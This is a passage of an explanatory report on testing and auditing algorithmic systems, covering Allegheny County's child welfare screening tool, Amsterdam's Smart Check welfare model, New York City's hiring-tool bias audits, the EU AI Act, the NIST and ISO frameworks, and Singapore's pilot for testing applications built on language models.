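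In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted most of this. It gave screeners three hours of training with real cases, hired two outside evaluators, and adopted a policy that the score should never override a worker's judgement. It was not concerned about consent or the use of relatives' records, because screeners could already open the same data. But in its 2024 paper, the county wrote that screeners could not efficiently review all those records without the tool. The tool therefore made much fuller use of records that screeners were already allowed to open.

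Before the launch, staff had to visit any household with a child under seven before deciding whether to investigate. In their review, Dare and Gambrill had pointed out that the developers' research suggested these visits reduced racial disparities. At the launch, the county nevertheless lowered the age for compulsory visits to under four, though staff could visit at any age if they thought it necessary.

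### What the first evaluation found

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared 31,190 children in reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with 33,966 in reports from December 2016 to May 2018. It left out the first four months after the launch, when the tool could score a household only if the county already had a record of one of the children.

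They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigators took further action or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. The table gives percentages before and after the launch.

| Measure | All children | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate decisions to investigate | 42.9 → 46.6 | 47.3 → 47.5 | 39.3 → 46.4 |
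| Accurate decisions not to investigate | 85.0 → 84.3 | 84.4 → 83.0 | 84.1 → 83.8 |
| Children investigated | 48.2 → 46.2 | 53.1 → 50.3 | 43.7 → 42.9 |

After adjusting for changes in the kinds of families reported, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated that the county correctly investigated about 24 more children a month, nearly all of them white. It also wrongly passed over about 11 more a month, roughly two-thirds of them Black, though chance could explain that increase.

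Decisions not to investigate became less accurate mainly for children aged four to six, for whom visits had just stopped being compulsory. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suggested that the new rule might be the reason. If so, part of the decline came from a rule change outside the model, and testing only the model's accuracy would have missed it.

They also fitted trend lines to the monthly figures. The accuracy of decisions to investigate rose by about 10 percentage points when the tool launched, then fell by about half a point a month. Overall, they found "a modest positive effect on some screening outcomes". The county had decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, so they could not fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at the time.

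Their measures also do not directly record whether a child was in danger, and better statistics would not fix that. Further action is the agency's own decision, and a second call shows only that somebody was worried again. Nobody knows how many of the children were really in danger. The county argues in its defence that investigators cannot see the score, so the score cannot directly influence their decision to open a case.

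### The argument over race

The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reported that the tool had reduced the racial gap in opening cases. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had been more cautious, reporting no large or consistent differences between racial groups across their measures. The reduction the county described came largely from investigators opening more cases on white children, so whether it made the process fairer depends on whether those children needed help.

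Later evidence is more favourable to the county. A second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), also looked at abuse reports, which the tool does not affect, so a gap that closed only for neglect reports was more likely to have closed because of the tool. According to the county's September 2023 summary, the gap in opening cases shrank by 92 per cent for neglect reports and 15 per cent for abuse reports. The gap in investigations shrank by 32 per cent and the gap in removals from home disappeared, but neither change was statistically significant. The county's 2024 paper repeats all three figures without reporting which were significant.

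The 2024 paper also cites Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who found that the racial gap in investigations of the highest-scoring reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The county has called this study independent, but Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool. Perhaps the strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, though it tested a similar model rather than the same one. The racial gap in investigations halved, and the gap in hospital stays for injuries fell by 56 per cent. Hospital stays are a better measure than investigations because the child welfare agency does not decide who is admitted.

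The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, published the most detailed criticism, *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). Gerchick and colleagues obtained the county's data and the weights of a version in use in 2021, then rebuilt the model with some of its inputs removed. Under the county's rules, the tool would have labelled 33 per cent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households.

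This does not contradict the county's figures, because the county compared people's decisions before and after the launch, while Gerchick and colleagues examined what the tool recommended. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff followed only 61 per cent of the tool's automatic recommendations to investigate. The ACLU cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the racial gap would have been larger if staff had always followed the tool. The tool's recommendations may well have been better than the old decisions but worse than the decisions staff made while using it.

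Part of the problem lies in giving a household its highest child's score. About 15 per cent of individual children score 18 or more. If the scores of four siblings were independent, the chance that at least one scored that high would be

1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.48

or 48 per cent. Siblings share many records, so the true increase is smaller, but the rule still raises scores for larger families. Household size does not explain the whole racial gap, because Black households scored higher than other households with the same number of children. Dare and Gambrill had described the rule in their summary of the tool without listing it as a concern.

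Gerchick and colleagues also removed records of juvenile probation, which affected 27 per cent of Black households and 9 per cent of others. The model's AUC, the ranking measure used for the hip detector, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing every variable that marks a person as having "ever" been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits had the same small effect. This seriously weakens the argument that the county should use the most accurate model. When two models are almost equally accurate but burden different families, somebody has to choose between them on other grounds.

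The tool also used records of mental health and addiction treatment from public services. Gerchick and colleagues found that scores differed by up to three points between people whose data were identical except that an alleged perpetrator had such a record. The 2017 review had not mentioned disability. The ACLU's team asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. The team tested a version the county has since replaced, but believed several of its design choices remained.

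### Which concerns led to tests

Staff judgement got more attention than most of the reviewers' conditions. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) surveyed staff at the start and again later. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a fault that had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the wrong ones they were shown. This is good evidence that they did not follow the tool blindly.

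Kawakami and colleagues found in interviews that screeners did not know which data the tool used. Some screeners reran it with altered details to work out how it behaved, and some felt pressure to agree with it. The county summarises these interviews in its 2024 paper.

The table matches each of the nine concerns in the review with the checks that followed.

| Concern in the review | Later check |
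|---|---|
| Consent | None, because the county set the concern aside |
| Records of other family members | None by the county; the ACLU examined how such records raise scores |
| False alarms and missed cases | Both evaluations by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, using the agency's later actions and new reports |
| Stigma | No measurement, though the county restricted who could see the scores |
| Racial disparity | Both evaluations, the ACLU's analysis and several academic studies |
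| Staff training and competence | Hornby Zeller's surveys, the study of wrong scores and later interviews |
| Effective help for families | Only indirectly, through new reports and removals from home within six months |
| Continued monitoring | The county commissioned evaluations published in 2018, 2019 and 2023 |
| Enough resources | Partly: the evaluators counted investigations but not whether services had enough staff or money |

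The early review influenced the tests, especially where the county could answer a concern from its own databases, but had much less effect where someone would have had to ask families. The review's list omitted the household score, the use of disability records and families' inability to challenge their scores, all of which the ACLU's researchers found years later.

### The families' objections and the county's answer

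For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Most responses were negative. Participants feared more surveillance and racism, wanted affected families to have more say, and thought the county would do more good by giving the money to families.

The county replied that their concerns about the tool did not appear justified. The researchers had not shown participants the evidence that racial gaps had shrunk, and some complaints were about child welfare in general. This is a fair answer to the claim that the tool makes bias worse, but a smaller racial gap does not address the objections of people who want the county to spend the money differently or who want a part in the decision.

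The county's best argument is that not using the tool also harms children, because screeners overlook some who are at high risk. These children are affected too, but they cannot take part in discussion groups. The county says that screeners working without the tool investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones. In California, 74.9 per cent of the children whom a similar model ranked as very high risk later went into foster care, compared with 50.3 per cent of an equally large group chosen with the usual manual assessment.

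This is a strong reason to improve on unaided screening, but prediction is not the only way to do so. The review compared the tool with other ways of assessing risk, but not with spending the same money on home visits or direct help. The county also has a model called Hello Baby. *AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts it with the screening tool because it steers families towards early support. Predictions about a family can therefore have different uses, and parents might accept one and reject another.

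The county now says on its web page about the tool that the independent analysis found it "ethically appropriate", but leaves out that this finding depended on the recommendations.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out in 2021 to show that a city could use AI to detect welfare fraud both ethically and effectively. Its model, Smart Check, selected applications for social assistance that seemed to need further investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's public algorithm register, the model was trained on historical data and used 15 data points. An employee of the city's enforcement department checked each application the model selected.

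The city took more precautions than most. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary on a technology speaker's website, it consulted stakeholders and left sensitive characteristics out of the 15 inputs. It also chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score. Leaving out nationality does not prevent bias, because other inputs can be correlated with it. The city therefore tested for bias by age, country of birth and nationality.

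The Digital Speaker reports that the tests found the model unfairly targeted migrants and men, and that the city responded by reweighting the training data. Reweighting can work as in this invented example. Suppose past investigators found problems in 100 of 200 migrants' files (50 per cent) and 200 of 800 other files (25 per cent), or 30 per cent of all files. To give both groups a rate of 30 per cent, the engineers count each problem file in the migrant group as 0.6 of a file, since 200 × 0.30 ÷ 100 = 0.6, and each problem file in the other group as 1.2, since 800 × 0.30 ÷ 200 = 1.2. They then adjust the weights of the files without problems in the other direction.

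In training, a problem in a Dutch national's file now counts twice as much as one in a migrant's. This balances the old records, but it cannot guarantee equal treatment of new applicants and may overcorrect.

The city then piloted the revised model on live applications. MIT Technology Review, working with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, used a public records request to obtain several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. The journalists reported in 2025 that the city had found the system neither fair nor effective in the pilot. It was biased against women and, according to The Digital Speaker, against Dutch nationals, and the city abandoned it.

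The council that represents welfare recipients had objected at the start to the use itself, so a less biased model would not have resolved its objection.

### Two ways to read the decision to stop

Amsterdam's defenders can say that testing ought to work this way. The city looked for bias before using the model, corrected what it found, and did not assume that the correction would hold. The pilot then revealed a bias that the earlier tests had not ruled out. The city had said in the register that the pilot would determine whether the new method was better for citizens, and it accepted the result despite having spent a lot of time and money. It also disclosed enough for outsiders to examine the failure.

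An early refusal would have carried risk too, because caseworkers would have kept choosing whom to investigate, and they may have biases that nobody had measured. An elected city government also has to consider taxpayers and people who might apply for benefits in future, so it could reasonably decide that an advisory council should not have a veto.

The opposing view is that the process had already failed before the first bias test. The council representing the people whom the city proposed to investigate had rejected the plan. The city went ahead anyway, tested the model's fairness on real applicants, and then dropped the system, as the council had wanted from the start, but for a different reason. If the pilot had found equal error rates and more problem applications, the council's objection would have been just as strong, but the city would have had good reason to keep the system.

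The first reading is more convincing about the tests and the second about the scoping. A live pilot that can really be stopped is a valuable safeguard, and the earlier bias tests had not been enough. But the pilot could only show whether Smart Check worked fairly and well, not whether the city should search for suspects among people asking for help. The council had raised that objection when the city could still have addressed it at little expense.

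Objectors in Amsterdam were at least heard before the system was built. Allegheny County says it engaged the community as part of its preparations, but two academics, Dare and Gambrill, carried out the formal ethical review after the county had chosen its developers. The decision not to score every child at birth shows that the project team could reject a use early. For scoring after a call, however, Dare and Gambrill considered how to make the tool acceptable, and no later evaluator was assigned to consider whether the county should have one. To make refusal a real possibility, an agency would need to hear from affected people before it hired a developer, and decide in advance who could stop the project and on what grounds.

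## Laws that prescribe the test and laws that prescribe the sequence, 2021 to 2026

Allegheny County and Amsterdam decided for themselves what to review and what to test. Since 2021, lawmakers have begun to make some of those decisions for organisations that use AI, in two different ways. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to commission one particular test of their hiring software. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets developers choose the tests but prescribes the order of work. Developers must start from the system's intended purpose, identify the risks that follow from it, and test the system before selling it, much as in SMACTR.

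New York City has enforced its law since July 2023, so there is evidence of how employers respond. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer also has to publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation for the audit.

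The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who move forward in the hiring process. Then

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination. A ratio of 0.75 falls below that threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law imposes no obligations on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. The employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

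An impact ratio can also look reassuring when a tool rejects one group much more often than another. If a tool passes 95 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the ratio is about 0.95, but the tool rejects women twice as often as men.

The auditor compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined groups can be very small. In one of the DCWP's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules therefore let the auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, provided the summary explains the omission and gives the group's size and selection rate. This avoids reporting ratios that mean little, but the smallest groups get the least scrutiny as a result.

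When a tool scores applicants but leaves the cut-off to the employer, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This may not reflect how the employer uses the scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25. An auditor who began with the use case would have asked how many people the employer interviews.

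### What the calculation leaves out

The bias audit does not cover whether a tool can tell good candidates from bad ones. Even a tool that picked applicants by tossing a coin would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, gives the example of software that vendors say can measure "grit" from a personality test or a video interview. The group also points out that the law requires no test for bias by disability, age or pregnancy.

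The DCWP illustrates its rules with an invented employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33, though the example includes only 12 Asian women. The employer complies once it has the audit and publishes the figures. Nobody has to explain what culture fit means or why an employer should score it. In SMACTR, those questions would come up in the ethical review, before anyone calculated a ratio.

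In testimony on the DCWP's draft rules, Stoyanovich (2023) said that the law's notice to candidates was more important than its bias audits. If the notice named the qualifications and characteristics that a tool screens for, applicants and others could judge whether the tool's predictions were valid. This would only work if candidates received and understood the notice.

The rules on data can also hide a problem at one employer. Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants, but they may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and each employer that contributed data can rely on the audit. Suppose a large employer receives applications from 900 women and 900 men and selects half of each group. A smaller employer receives applications from 100 women and 100 men and selects 30 women and 50 men. In the pooled data, the tool selects 48 per cent of women and 50 per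 cent of men, a ratio of 0.96. At the smaller employer, the ratio is 0.60.

The rules also leave open what the auditor is testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that a bias audit might cover the tool alone, the whole decision process around it, or some part of that process. If recruiters follow high scores for men but second-guess high scores for women, for example, an audit of the scores alone would miss this difference in treatment.

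Companies that sell audits have noticed such gaps too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the software their firm, Eticas, built to carry out the New York calculations. They list problems with the law's data requirements, coverage of demographic groups and choice of metrics. Eticas would gain from a more demanding law, but the arithmetic above supports their criticisms.

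### Employers who can rule themselves out

The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The DCWP defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 30 per cent and references 30 per cent is covered. If it lowered the score to 35 per cent and raised the interview to 40 per cent, it would no longer be covered unless it used the score to overrule people, even though the software and perhaps most of the decisions would stay the same.

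Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers had complied. They had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The students and researchers found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

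The evidence does not show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. The students did not submit applications, so they would also have missed any notices sent by email. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

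Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Auditors had also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous people.

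An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad result. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding audits for this reason, but the pattern is what one would expect if they were. Published audits later became more common, and researchers had found 116 by early November 2024, but these audits cannot show how many tools went unaudited.

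### The Comptroller checks the enforcer

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies that had published bias audits and found at least 17 potential violations. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the DCWP had reviewed the same companies and found one problem.

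Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, so all of them had made some effort to comply.

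The DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's public information line, to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the DCWP. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even if 311 had routed every call correctly, few applicants would know that software had rejected them, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law.

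In the DCWP's defense, Mayuga (2025) told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work. In its reply to the Comptroller, the DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

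Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement would produce more audits and make them more accurate, but they still wouldn't cover disability, age or whether the tool works.

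### When the client sets the scope

A contract can narrow an audit, as a law can. ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered a single use case, but ORCAA had asked people what worried them, so it still found the ethnic gap in unscored videos. The New York calculation would probably have missed that gap, because it compares people whom the tool has scored or selected.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a narrower audit of another hiring company, pymetrics. Applicants play short computer games, and the company's models compare their play with that of successful employees. Computer scientists at Northeastern University read the source code to check whether it correctly applied pymetrics' own fairness test, which uses the four-fifths rule, and whether human error or misconduct could defeat that test. They concluded that the software did what the company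 claimed. They did not check whether applicants who play the games well go on to do the job well.

Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees. In the audit's favor, the researchers saw the code, which outsiders rarely do, and they gave a definite answer to a definite question. But an applicant who reads that a hiring test has passed an independent audit will probably assume that somebody checked whether it was a good test.

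Critics call this audit-washing. Goodman and Trehu, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), compare it to greenwashing, in which trivial steps earn a company a reputation for protecting the environment. An audit can have this effect even if every statement in it is true, because readers are reassured by what they assume it covered. Local Law 144 creates the same risk on a larger scale. A company can announce that it has passed its legally required bias audit, although the law has no pass mark.

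### The case for a fixed test

Despite these faults, a fixed test lets readers compare results and gives the client less room to choose a flattering measure, because every auditor has to make the same calculation. ORCAA's matrix for HireVue and the ethical review for Allegheny County were more probing in some ways, but nobody could compare them to tell which system treated people better. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues for audits against criteria set in advance, as in financial auditing, and derives such criteria for Local Law 144.

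Prescribing the test also lets other people check the work. Wright and colleagues could count how many of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, but only because the auditors had all reported the same metric. Because the rules specified what each audit had to contain, the Comptroller's staff could show that the DCWP had overlooked problems. If the law had only told employers to assess their risks carefully, it would have been much harder to prove that an employer or the city had done a poor job.

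New York's rules are weak partly because they give employers a great deal of discretion over whether to have an audit at all, even though auditors have little discretion over the calculation. The city could tighten the definition and collect every audit in a public register while keeping the fixed test. It could also add calculations for other groups where employers hold the data. But a fixed test will always miss harms specific to one tool or workplace, such as a timed game that shuts out applicants with a hand tremor.

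Other American states have not copied the New York test. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race and other protected characteristics. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires detailed notices instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to run the tests most relevant to their own tools, but an applicant may have to bring a claim before anyone sees the results.

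### Article 9 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others because of how they are used, for example in recruitment, credit scoring or decisions about welfare benefits. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Article 9, as adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout its life. The developer first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. It then adopts measures against these risks and tests the system, at the latest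 before putting it on the market. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose.

The table applies these steps to an imaginary product that scores recorded interviews for receptionist jobs. The threshold is illustrative, because the Act does not set one.

| Step in Article 9 | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | To help recruiters decide whom to interview in person |
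| Foreseeable misuse | A busy recruiter rejects everyone below a certain score without watching the videos |
| Risk | The speech recognition misunderstands applicants who stammer, so they get low scores |
| Measure | The software sends unclear recordings to a person and gives them no score |
| Metric and threshold, set before testing | The software mistranscribes at most 2 percentage points more words for applicants who stammer than for others |
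| After sale | The developer collects complaints and results from employers and revises the list of risks |

New York auditors would not have to run this test, though it could matter a great deal to applicants. Setting the threshold beforehand is also a clear improvement on SMACTR, which does not require it.

Article 9 requires the developer to identify risks and to test the system, but it does not require a separate test for each risk. The maker of the interview software could record the danger to applicants who stammer, mention it in the instructions, and test only the average accuracy of the transcripts. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, so an inspector might object that it was not, but would have to argue this case by case.

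The developer also chooses the metrics and thresholds. For recruitment software, it generally assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor. The EU is less demanding here than New York, which requires an independent auditor and publication. An Article 9 file may contain much better tests than a bias audit, but job applicants will not normally see it.

Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. This suits the problem with stammering but is less suited to an objection to the use itself, like the one Amsterdam's welfare recipients raised. The Act separately bans some unacceptable uses, such as software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. For other uses, no step in Article 9 calls for asking the people affected whether the system should exist.

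### Article 27 and the organisation that uses the system

Article 27 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using certain high-risk systems. The written assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups are likely to be affected, and what specific harms they could suffer. It also describes how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

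A city's assessment can include information that the developer of a welfare model may not have and cannot easily get. For example, if the city's caseworkers have twice as many files as another city's, they have less time to question a score, and the city should include that in its assessment.

The duty to write an assessment falls mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that used the interview software to hire receptionists would have to write one, but a hotel chain doing the same generally would not. Local Law 144 covers both kinds of employer.

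Article 27 does not require the deployer to test anything. A city could write that its model might be biased against women, describe its complaints procedure, and start using the model. Amsterdam did much more when it piloted Smart Check, and the pilot revealed the bias. The Article also does not require the deployer to consult the affected groups, although the Act's preamble suggests involving their representatives where appropriate. The assessment draws on information from the developer, so a risk the developer missed could easily be missing from the assessment too.

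### New dates and missing standards

The EU postponed these duties before they took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and welfare tools, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as a hip fracture detector sold as a medical device, now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

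One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A developer that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

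The Act relies on standards for detail, but those standards do not exist yet. Until they do, each developer has to decide alone which metric suits a hiring tool and how large a difference between groups is too large. Engineers had the same problem with published AI principles in 2020. Standards that set common metrics for common risks could make results under the Act somewhat more comparable, as New York's are, while Article 9 would still require developers to look for other risks.

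Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment was more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not change. People who want stronger protection object that applicants and welfare claimants must wait another 16 months for duties that lawmakers had already agreed. The delay is easier to defend if the standards arrive well before December 2027. Otherwise, developers will face the same uncertainty on the new date.

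### Voluntary frameworks from NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) quotes NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences, much as FMEA grades likelihood and severity.

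Under "map", an organisation documents a system's intended purposes, its setting and users, and its possible effects on people. NIST expects the organisation to then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead, a step that SMACTR lacks. Under "measure", the organisation chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and documents any risks it will not or cannot measure.

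This is the most direct link between a named risk and a test in any of these documents, but it is only a recommendation, so a company can leave out the hardest risks or ignore the framework entirely without breaking a rule.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems, gives guidance on the earlier part of the work. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible, and how to document intended uses, foreseeable misuse, affected people, and likely benefits and harms. An organisation could use it to write a good social impact assessment, but it does not prescribe a test for each harm the assessment identifies.

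| Law or framework | Who has to follow it | Does naming a risk lead to a required test? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers in New York City whose tools meet the definition | No, the calculation is the same whatever the risks |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly: testing is compulsory, but not for each risk |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private organisations, from December 2027 | No, the deployer only has to write an assessment |
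| NIST framework | Nobody, unless a contract or another law requires it | No, but NIST recommends measuring the most significant risks first |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Nobody, unless a contract or another law requires it | No |

NIST's advice to document unmeasured risks could easily be added to either law. In New York, the published summary would have to include a statement that nobody had tested the tool for bias by age or disability, or checked whether it could identify good workers. In Europe, the developer of the interview software would have to admit that it had listed stammering as a risk and never tested for it. These statements would not protect applicants directly, but they would make it harder for a company to present a narrow audit as a broad one.

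## Testing applications built on language models, 2025 to 2026

Singapore let companies choose which risks to test for and which tests to use, then published what they had learned, whereas New York City prescribes a single test and the European Union prescribes an order of work. In February 2025, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May, they had paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations' applications used large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and can summarise documents, answer questions and hold conversations.

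Most earlier testing had focused on the models alone. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons for testing whole applications. First, tolerance for errors depends on the use. A hospital, for example, can accept far fewer invented facts than a company helpdesk. Second, an application connects the model to databases, filters and other software, any of which can fail even when the model works well.

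### Choosing the risks and the metrics

The organisers divide test design into four choices. The deployer and the tester decide which risks matter most, how to measure each one, what inputs to give the application, and who or what will judge the outputs. Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, one of the testing firms, told the AI Verify Foundation that running tests and computing numbers was easy, and that the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them.

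Each deployer began by naming the risks it cared about most. Deployers named inaccuracy for 15 of the 17 applications, harmful content for nine, breaking rules specific to the use (such as those on investment advice) for nine, and unfair bias for five.

Some deployers started with a long published list of AI risks and rated each one for their own use. The bank Standard Chartered did this with PwC for a tool that drafts emails to wealth management clients. Others started by asking what mattered to the organisation and the people affected, as Changi Airport did for its public chatbot. According to the AI Verify Foundation, a published list is more reassuring when compliance with regulations is the main concern. Starting from the organisation's own concerns is often faster, but the organisation may have to justify its choices later.

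Testers use metrics to quantify risks, but metrics with the same name can measure different things. Many testers measure "faithfulness", or how well an answer agrees with the documents that the application consulted. One definition counts a statement as faithful only if the documents support it, while another requires only that they not contradict it. If an airport chatbot says that a lounge has showers and its documents don't mention showers, the statement is faithful only under the second definition.

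Averages can mislead too. A hospital tool that extracts seven of eight facts correctly scores 87.5 per cent, but if the one it gets wrong is the number of growths in a patient's bowel, the summary may be useless. The organisers therefore want an expert in the field to approve each metric.

### Why testers rarely relied on standard benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with agreed answers or marking criteria. It suits risks that are much the same everywhere, such as toxic language or insecure code, but it cannot show whether a chatbot has correctly explained one bank's internal rules, because no public test set contains them. The testers of a Singaporean health chatbot found fixed or universal test sets inadequate for real applications, although they used generic benchmarks to look for unsafe content (AI Verify Foundation, *AIDX x Synapxe*, 2025).

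| Test data | What the tester uses | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A standard set of tasks | The risk is similar in most applications |
| Use-case data | Past records or realistic invented examples of the application's own work | An expert can say what the right answer is |
| Simulation | Large numbers of invented but plausible inputs, including rare situations | Users may ask things that past records don't contain |
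| Red-teaming | Adversarial inputs, often adapted to the application's replies | Outsiders or staff might try to misuse the application |

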